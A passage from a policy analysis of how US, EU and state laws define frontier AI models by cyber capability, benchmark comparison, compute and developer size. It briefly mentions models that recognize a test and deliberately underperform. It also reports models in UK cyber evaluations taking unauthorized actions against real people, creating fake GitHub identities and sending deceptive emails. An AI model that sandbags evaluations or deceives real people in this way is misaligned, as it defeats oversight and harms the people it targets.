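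Only cyber ability counts under this text. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although this is one of the main risks that SB 53 and the EU's rules are meant to address. The narrow scope fits the order's main focus on defending computer systems. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government thus treats covered models as dangerous but also wants defenders to have them early.

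The order calls for a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can work with the government to choose those partners.

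The order counts the 30 days back from the date trusted partners get access, though news reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". If a company planned to give trusted partners access on October 1 and release the model publicly on November 15, the government could have the model from September 1, 75 days before the public release. The order sets no date for a company that plans to skip the partner stage.

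Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licenses, preclearance or permits, and the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still saw "significant institutional architecture" in the voluntary arrangement, because the order sets up classified benchmarks and a review period before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, put more weight on the limits. The order invokes no statute that would support compulsory licensing, so Just Security expected the courts to quickly stop any attempt to impose it.

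That analysis holds for the order taken alone. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the action rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the withdrawal and the limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the government's request as confirmation that the order had, in practice, created an involuntary approval system. These episodes show that the government can obtain compliance without the order, but not that the NSA's threshold played any part, since the 60 days for developing it had not run out.

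### The unpublished framework

The deadline was August 1. Two days later an official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House briefed these companies and several others, including Meta and Nvidia, while the rest of the industry had to find out from the press.

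Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

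This reported definition does not fully match the order, which uses a single measure, cyber ability, with a cutoff. "National-security risk" could also include biological weapons or military uses, and "state-of-the-art" depends on what competitors have built. A developer may have to meet the general description and also score above the NSA's classified threshold, or officials may be judging case by case. Companies outside the briefings cannot tell which, and even those that attended reportedly left without definitions.

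The administration has offered little justification for withholding the framework. The order classifies the cyber benchmarking process and allows assessments to be shared with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", but it does not classify the framework. When *Axios* asked about this, a White House official replied, without giving a reason for withholding it, that the administration was not obliged to "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

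A better argument for keeping at least the benchmark secret is that a detailed list of tasks would show foreign governments and criminals which techniques the NSA finds alarming. Developers could also train on the published tasks, or avoid training on them, until the score no longer reflected the model's general ability. Neither concern applies strongly to the definition of a covered model, the list of officials who decide, or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

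Critics of the secrecy hold a range of political views. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors enforceable rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's program. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge, one whose decisions outsiders could question. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies involved in the discussions.

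The fullest criticism comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that secret criteria make favoritism hard to detect. For example, an administration could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release. The center calls for Congress to require disclosure and judicial review, and possibly to give itself the power to override a restriction. It offers no evidence that either kind of favoritism has happened, but public criteria would make such abuses easier to prove.

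The administration did not publish the framework in the autumn. In October, *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the center's article, still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. As of December 2026, the best public description of the US federal definition is still a press account of a private briefing in August.

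### Can tests come early enough?

Test results arrive much later than a compute estimate. By the time testers find that a finished model can hack at an expert level, engineers may have been using it for weeks, and someone may have stolen the weights from a poorly protected server.

Developers can reduce this delay by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save during training. Google's alert thresholds serve the same purpose across generations of models. The order also lets a developer ask about a model still under development. But at the August meeting officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes technical sense, because an early checkpoint has not had its final training or been connected to its tools, so it may look much weaker than the product. However, the government then learns the answer when the company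 has already planned its launch and has little time to change the model.

Heim and Koessler's two-step design partly fills the gap because the compute threshold can trigger security and testing duties before any test results are available. It doesn't cover an efficient model that never reaches the threshold, which is why the EU kept the option of designating such models.

### Can tests miss a dangerous ability?

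If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has that capability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. The testers may have given the model too little time, a poor prompt or the wrong software, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. The model might also have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. A customer with better tools could succeed months later with the same weights.

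The usual response is to test under conditions that favor the model, with safeguards off and good tools supplied, and to leave a margin for error. OpenAI and Anthropic left such a margin when they applied stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had a given ability. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which seems right for severe harms, but it makes the threshold less exact than its written definition suggests. As models improve, developers will be unable to rule out such abilities in more and more of them, and a company under commercial pressure has to be willing to keep applying the stricter safeguards.

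Keeping a government benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to deliberately tune a model to fail it. The NSA's testers could still underestimate the model by getting less out of it than a determined attacker would. Outside scientists could normally look for that kind of mistake, but they would need access to the method.

Realistic tests can also cause harm. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cyber evaluations in July 2026, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, conditions that make a test informative. It has since been building tighter network controls and live monitoring. A law that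 bases a model's legal status on such tests therefore has to regulate the testing too.

### Can developers plan for a capability threshold?

A company can budget for 10^26 operations, but it cannot reliably predict whether a model will be "state-of-the-art" or how it will score on a test the company has not seen. Scaling laws predict a model's average error fairly well, but particular abilities are harder to forecast, so a company may learn only from the finished model that it needs another month and a more secure data center. Axios reported that companies were pressing for early clarity on whether models in development were likely to be covered.

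This uncertainty is less of a problem for the leading companies, which can assume that each new flagship will qualify, than for a company just behind them. That company can ask the government under the order, but the answer may come late and applies to only one model. In the EU, a provider whose model is below the compute threshold can proceed without the safety duties until the Commission designates the model. This gives companies a clear default, but it leaves a dangerous model outside the tier while the Commission decides.

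Publishing the thresholds would remove some of the uncertainty without revealing the test. Medical boards already keep their exam questions secret but publish the subjects, the format and the consequences of failing. The NSA could similarly disclose that a model counts as frontier once it can, for instance, take over a defended corporate network without human help, while keeping the network and the scoring classified.

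### Can anyone contest the result?

In the EU, providers can use the rebuttal and reassessment procedures. The Commission must also let a provider respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine (EUR-Lex). These processes are slow and put most of the work on the provider, but the criteria are public, so the provider at least knows what it has to disprove.

A developer that disagrees with the NSA has no comparable way to challenge its decision. The developer may not know the threshold, the tasks or how close its model came, and the order gives it no rights to enforce in court. Formally, it needs no appeal because participation is voluntary. Covered status imposes no duties, and the developer can decline the review and release its model.

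That answer depends on whether a company can refuse without consequences. After the export controls on Anthropic, a company's lawyers would have reason to doubt that, even if the government never mentioned the controls. The people a mistaken "not covered" decision could harm most also have no part in the process. A hospital whose network a model could attack has no way to learn that the NSA tested the model, or to argue that the agency set the threshold too high. The government could limit classified test material to cleared reviewers, such as an independent panel or a judge, and publish a summary of the definition and the reasons for each decision. Neither the order nor the reported framework provides for this.

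## Defining frontier by comparison with the best models

Compute and capability thresholds are fixed, so AI development eventually passes them. Some texts avoid this by comparing a model with the best ones of its time, which fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" as a boundary that moves outward as people advance. When seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023, the leading models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A threshold set at their level would by now cover many routine products, while a rule for models that beat the best of their time would still cover only a few, without amendment.

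There is also a safety argument for defining frontier by comparison. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the most capable systems are, other things being equal, the least well understood, because they are new. If millions of people have used a model for two years, its worst faults have probably been found. A comparison is also easier to test. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) note in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that testers must get the best possible performance out of a model to rule out a dangerous ability, but not to rank it against others.

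But a comparative rule has to specify which models to compare against and how close a model must come to them, and the existing texts differ on both.

### Exceeding, matching or trailing by a year

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the July 2023 commitments, which apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of released models that a new one would have to beat are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this definition left out any model only as capable as GPT-4.

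The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the text sets a fixed capability threshold at about the level of GPT-4, which will become outdated as models improve, like any other fixed threshold. If it means the date of each new release, the clauses cover a model only if it is more capable than everything then on the market. The second company to reach a new level would then have no duties under these clauses, so a developer could avoid them by letting a rival launch first.

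The Seoul commitments of May 2024, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), close that gap by covering highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, in Article 3(64), is almost identical but refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. "Recorded" suggests that someone must have measured the capability, which would exclude what a company's unreleased models can do out of public view. Neither text specifies how many models count as "the most advanced".

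Two other definitions include models up to a year behind the best. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body, defines a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The forum uses this definition for membership and deliberately made it broader than the state of the art so that more companies could contribute. To decide which systems auditors should examine, Brundage and colleagues propose defining frontier systems as those that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks.

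These two definitions can still classify the same model differently. Suppose a company finishes a record-setting model in January, uses it privately and releases it in June. A rival reaches the same level the following March. The rival's model is frontier under the forum's definition, because the first model has been on the market for only nine months. But if "state of the art" includes private models, the rival's model is 14 months behind and falls outside the definition that Brundage and colleagues use.

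### Three models from October 2026

Which models count as "frontier" can depend heavily on a definition's wording, as real scores show. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the index results for October 23, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 55, and three models tied at 53: Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meta's Muse Wonder, launched the same month, ranked below Kimi (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis listed Muse Wonder at 44 in November.

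| Comparison | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (55) | Muse Wonder (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the best models of July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exceeds every other released model | Yes | No | No |
| Matches or exceeds the single best model | Yes | No | No |
| Matches or exceeds a leading group that starts at 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outperforms all models widely deployed for 12 months | Yes | Yes | Probably |
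| No more than a year behind the best | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Some entries are marked "probably" because comparing Muse Wonder with the leading models of October 2025 requires scores from the same version of the index, and Artificial Analysis revises the index as tests become too easy. Scores have risen so fast that Muse Wonder very likely beats those models, but its score of 44 alone does not establish this.

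"Exceeds" and "matches" give the same results for these three models, but different results when the best models tie. Without Opus 5.5 and Kimi, the three models tied on 53 would all match the frontier, but none would exceed it.

Kimi's status under the Seoul and EU wording depends on whether "the most advanced models" means the top model or a group. People who use the phrase tend to assume a broad group. The Center for American Progress adopts the Seoul definition and calls it a "moving relative benchmark". It sees OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly in the lead, but also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot as developers of frontier models. If the first three are clearly ahead, the other five do not strictly match them.

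There is also no agreed margin for deciding that one model matches another. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares open and closed models on a scale that sets the best result on each test in each period at 100. It considers DeepSeek V3 to have matched GPT-4o in December 2024, when V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether a gap of 1.4 points is a tie, so one that wanted to stay out of scope could reasonably decide that its model fell short.

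### Turning "match" into a number

The EU most urgently needs a precise answer because "high-impact capabilities" is a legal category backed by fines. Hobbhahn and colleagues developed a method for the Joint Research Centre that does not bind the Commission. Testers run the model on a set of existing benchmarks, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores that best captures how a large set of models differ. Their example uses four benchmarks and more than 30 models.

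Very hard science questions (GPQA-diamond) carry the largest weight, 3.27. Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) has a weight of 2.60, mathematics (MATH-level-5) 2.30 and programming (HumanEval) 1.98. Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the final score is the weighted sum of the results minus 5.25.

A reference model sets the threshold. With GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the threshold is 0.99.

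For example, a hypothetical model that scores 70% on broad knowledge, 42% on science, 55% on mathematics and 88% on programming has a total of 0.95, just below the threshold. If the developer raises the science score to 44%, the total becomes 1.02 and the model counts as having high-impact capabilities.

The method gives an exact way to calculate whether a model matches the reference model, but Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk. They mention OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as alternatives for a simplified version. Choosing a stronger reference model would shrink the category even if the models being compared stayed the same.

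To limit the burden on weak models, the proposal would exempt any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro from further testing. It also advises testers to avoid benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run. To discourage developers from underperforming deliberately, it relies on commercial pressure, since customers see the same scores, and on the regulator's ability to rerun the tests.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. They count a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish between them. They suspected that HumanEval had already reached that point in May 2025, months into the study.

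The EU's compute threshold is also meant to change, but only when the Commission amends it. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and *Recital 111* calls the original figure an initial threshold.

### How far behind is an open model?

Researchers calculate how many months a model lags by finding when a leading model first reached the same benchmark score. This measure depends on the benchmark just as heavily as a judgment about whether two models match, even though it sounds more objective.

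*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses data from Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models lag the closed frontier. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

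Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Part of the difference may be because developers can train toward a public test or because its questions can leak into the training data.

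All these figures are below 12 months, so the leading open models are frontier under both one-year definitions. If a law instead covered only models within six months of the best, Kimi and Ergo would both qualify on Raschka's figures, Ergo by less than a week, but a typical leading open model would not qualify on Epoch AI's cyber figure. The private-test figures are close enough to a year that one strong new closed model could mean the leading open models no longer qualify even under the one-year definitions.

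A model can also have mediocre general scores but be dangerous in one area. The Frontier Model Forum lets a model qualify through either conventional benchmarks or "high-risk capability assessments", so a model that is outstanding at hacking but mediocre overall could count. Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks, but they acknowledge that this misses some dangerous systems and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. The "state-of-the-art" test reported in the unpublished US framework does not specify which kind of score counts.

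### Comparing a model with its predecessors

A company can also compare a new model with its own earlier ones. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which a second group of companies signed that September, applied to models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company had produced. This suited companies behind the frontier, which might never have built anything better than GPT-4. It also covered a weak developer's modest improvement on its own best model but excluded a leading developer's second-best model, however dangerous.

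Companies now use similar comparisons mainly to decide when to repeat expensive tests. Twelve had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. A full assessment can take specialists in biology or hacking weeks, and a company may release a dozen minor updates in a year. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum hopes that better automated tests and training measurements will identify concerning models before a company runs a full assessment.

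Anthropic's October 2024 policy had one of the most exact triggers. It required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods also triggered an assessment. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

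Whether a model needs full testing can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a developer fully tests model A, then releases B with twice A's effective compute and C with twice B's. If the developer compares each model only with the previous one, neither B nor C reaches a fourfold increase, and the developer could avoid full testing indefinitely by continuing to take small steps. Anthropic's rule instead requires comparing C with A, the last fully tested model. C has four times A's effective compute, so it triggers an assessment.

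OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgment. It covered every frontier model the company planned to release externally, agents that substantially extended the frontier, and smaller updates or distilled models with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It also covered changes such as publishing the weights, if an earlier assessment no longer applied as a result. The framework gave o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but set no numerical test for the term.

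#### "Similarly safe or safer"

The EU applies this idea to individual risks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts, reduces some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given risk, such as cyberattack. Providers of systemic-risk models can choose to follow the chapter to show that they comply with the AI Act.

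The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The provider must know it well, which is easiest if the provider built it, and must have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
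- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A provider that meets these conditions does not, for example, need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or apply the full rules.

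This test suits safety better than a ranking of general ability does. A new model can be the world's best at translation and still qualify for lighter treatment on biological weapons. A cheap, unremarkable model with weaker safeguards does not qualify on low scores alone. The new model is compared with one that someone has examined, so a rival's launch does not affect the comparison.

The code's security rules use a cruder comparison, exempting a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But GPT-6 Astra scored two points below Kimi on a general index in October, and Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi's weights on November 4. That score should not exempt OpenAI from guarding GPT-6 Astra's weights, especially since open models lag further behind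 in hacking. The exemption makes sense only if "inferior" also covers dangerous capabilities.

### The dispute over GPT-4.1

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at programmers, through its API without a system card. OpenAI normally uses these reports to describe a model's risks and tests. A spokesperson told *TechCrunch* that GPT-4.1 would not have a separate card because it was "not a frontier model".

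Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that system cards were voluntary but were the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important. When the model was added to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision, writing that GPT-4.1 introduced no new way of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

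Whether OpenAI was right depends on the test and the models compared. By its launch figures, GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, ahead of o1 at 41% and o3-mini at 49%. On the science questions in GPQA-diamond, it scored about 66%, behind o1's 76%. OpenAI could therefore call GPT-4.1 its best model for practical programming and still say that it had stronger models for reasoning. GPT-4.1 did not lead the industry on the programming test, where models from Google and Anthropic scored higher.

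In signing the July 2023 commitments, OpenAI agreed to publish reports on all significant new public releases in scope. If scope depended on comparison with the best model on the market in April 2025, GPT-4.1 was out of scope and OpenAI kept its commitment. If the comparison was with GPT-4, OpenAI should have published a report on it. GPT-4.1 was also clearly better than the leading models of April 2024, so it was a frontier model under the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped found.

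OpenAI had not applied the distinction consistently. Two months earlier, it had published a system card for GPT-4.5 that at first described the model as not a frontier model, a phrase OpenAI later removed. The better argument for its position on GPT-4.1 is that a slightly different model does not need a long new document if an existing one covers its risks. To make that argument, OpenAI would have had to name the earlier assessment and show that it still applied, much as the EU's code now requires, instead of only saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

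OpenAI has since disclosed more about its safety testing. In May 2025 it launched a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1. It published cards for GPT-5 and for its gpt-oss open-weight models, although the latter were weaker than its best closed models. It has covered smaller updates, such as GPT-5.1, with addenda to earlier cards. For models above California's compute threshold, the duty to report no longer depends on whether the developer calls them frontier.

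### When rivals improve

A comparative definition can release a model from scrutiny even though the model hasn't changed. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. By December 4, it trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A regulator who thought in October that Kimi matched the most advanced models might well disagree six weeks later, even though people could still misuse it in all the same ways.

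Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities when the regulator raises the threshold. This follows from the legal definition, which refers to the most advanced models but gives no date for the comparison.

The argument for defining frontier models by comparison is that an older model adds little danger once better ones are widely available. A criminal who can use a stronger model has no reason to use an older one such as Kimi, and a regulator with limited staff should focus on new abilities. This argument works when the stronger model is just as easy to misuse. It fails if the stronger model is closed, monitored and trained to refuse harmful requests, while anyone can download and modify the older one. The criminal will then choose the older model for its weaker safeguards, even though the closed model is more capable.

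Models behind the frontier can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The danger came from the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it to users, which a better model elsewhere would not have shortened. Better defenses could eventually make an old hacking model harmless, for instance if newer models find and repair the flaws it can exploit. But a regulator would have to check that this had happened, because the date of a competitor's launch is poor evidence of it.

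The pace of progress also changes how much a one-year definition covers. Suppose the best score on an index rises from 40 to 60 in a year. Every model above 40 is then less than a year behind, including many far weaker than the leader. If the best score rises only from 58 to 60, a model scoring 55 falls outside the definition. Brundage and colleagues recognize that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope, and they want any codified threshold to be easy to change.

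Developers cannot control or reliably predict what their competitors will release. A company might plan a model for October, expecting it to lead the market, and find in September that two rivals have overtaken it. This uncertainty matters less if a comparison can add duties but not remove them. A law could bring a model into scope when it comes close to the best models of its time, and keep it there until tests show that the danger has fallen or that an adequate defense exists. The EU's reassessment procedure for models designated by the Commission could work this way, since the provider has to give reasons before its duties end, though a competitor's higher score should not be a sufficient reason.

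## Defining coverage by the size of the developer

A law can cover any AI developer that earns or spends more than a set amount, instead of basing coverage on a model's compute, test scores or comparison with rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for this approach, which they call entity-based regulation. They want the developer's size to decide whom the law covers, though the rules could still deal with models. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, and their examples range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

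### Risks that come from the company

Some of the dangers in frontier AI have little to do with the features of any one model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about how a developer handles its models would miss them. For example, a developer could guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It could fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its models safe. It could also quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures.

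Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company's best model is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks secret biological information, and a much weaker model at the company has some but can do little with it. Assessing each model alone might reveal nothing alarming. A rule that applies to the company could require it to assess the two working together. A hidden fault in one model can also spread if the company uses that model to train its successors or to watch for intruders.

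Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. American law regulates drugs mostly product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier. Regulators supervise banks themselves, because a bank's safe product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's processes fail. AI resembles banking in this respect while the developer keeps running and changing its models, but less so once the developer publishes the weights, because it no longer controls the copies.

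Regulating the company also means lawmakers don't have to define a "new" model. Developers update their models constantly, and a law that requires a report on each new model must specify which updates count as new. Under a company-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report big decisions between those reports, whether it called the result a new model or a new feature.

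### Counting money instead of operations

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they also suggest counting only compute spending.

They argue that regulators without technical training can follow which companies lead the field, and what those companies spend, more easily than changes in model design. A spending threshold should also need fewer updates. It avoids questions that arise when counting operations, such as how to count a training run that fails and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release. Under an operations count, regulators might also have to decide whether to cover a cheap new model because an older, covered model discovered its design.

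A spending test also avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous abilities in their models. If such an ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one, whereas its spending is the same whatever its testers find.

Spending on AI research can also be hard to measure. A cloud company may use the same chips to serve customers and to train its own models, so someone has to decide what share of their cost counts as AI research. A developer could also split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already handle this tactic in other areas, for instance through banking rules that consider common control. They expect attempts to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but it is a weaker indicator of what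 a company is building.

### California's two tiers

SB 53 uses a compute test to identify frontier developers, then uses revenue to identify which of them are "large." A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

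Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also follow a published safety framework, include their risk assessment results in their transparency reports, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

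*SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the tiers place stricter duties on companies with more resources and keep a minimum for the rest. The analysis lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gives no separate reason for choosing $500 million, so the figure looks like a political compromise rather than an estimate of where the danger begins. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue was above the old threshold but has only the basic duties under the new one.

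Those basic duties are also weakly enforced, because the act's fines for failing to publish a required document or report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York first measured size by the cost of computing. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that the legislature passed that year, a model could be "frontier" in two ways:

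- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.
- Its developer made it by distillation from such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million.

Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run, excluding failed experiments, at average published US cloud prices when training began. A developer with unusually cheap chips still had to use those prices. An earlier version of the bill, printed by the New York State Senate, had no $5 million minimum, so it would have counted even a distilled model that cost a few thousand dollars.

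The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Anyone who had trained a model of the first kind had already spent that much, so the spending threshold mattered only for a company that trained only distilled models. If each model cost $6 million, such a company would have needed 17 of them to qualify. The distillation clause therefore mainly covered the cheaper models that large developers distilled from their own flagships, and did little about small imitators.

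On March 27, 2026, Governor Hochul signed the replacement she had negotiated with legislators, according to Cooley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes it as largely California's text, with several of New York's own provisions kept.

| | Original act | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Foundation model trained with over 10^26 operations |
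| Large developer | Over $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models | Frontier developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Transparency and incident reports |
| Unreasonably risky models | Large developers may not deploy them | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

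New York's new revenue test removes some companies from the class of large developers and adds others, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes it as narrowing the class. It excludes a laboratory that spends heavily and earns little. But the original act did not cover a high-revenue company that trains a model past 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the new test makes that company a large frontier developer. The amended act also extends basic duties to smaller frontier developers, though New York, like California, can fine only large developers for neglecting them.

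The New York State Senate's new text adds a registration system that California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement identifying its main owners. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers accept that they are large frontier developers.

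Nothing replaced the distillation clause, so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. A large developer can therefore sell a small distilled model that is nearly as capable as its flagship without publishing a transparency report on it or covering it in its safety framework. The regulator can make rules and ask for more reports, but the statute defines "frontier model".

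### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would add a spending test to the revenue test. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the broader act required even an ordinary "frontier developer" to have more than $50 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, moves that threshold to the middle tier, so the lowest tier has no financial test.

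| Tier | Financial test over the past 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports; incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework that meets federal minimums; yearly independent audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

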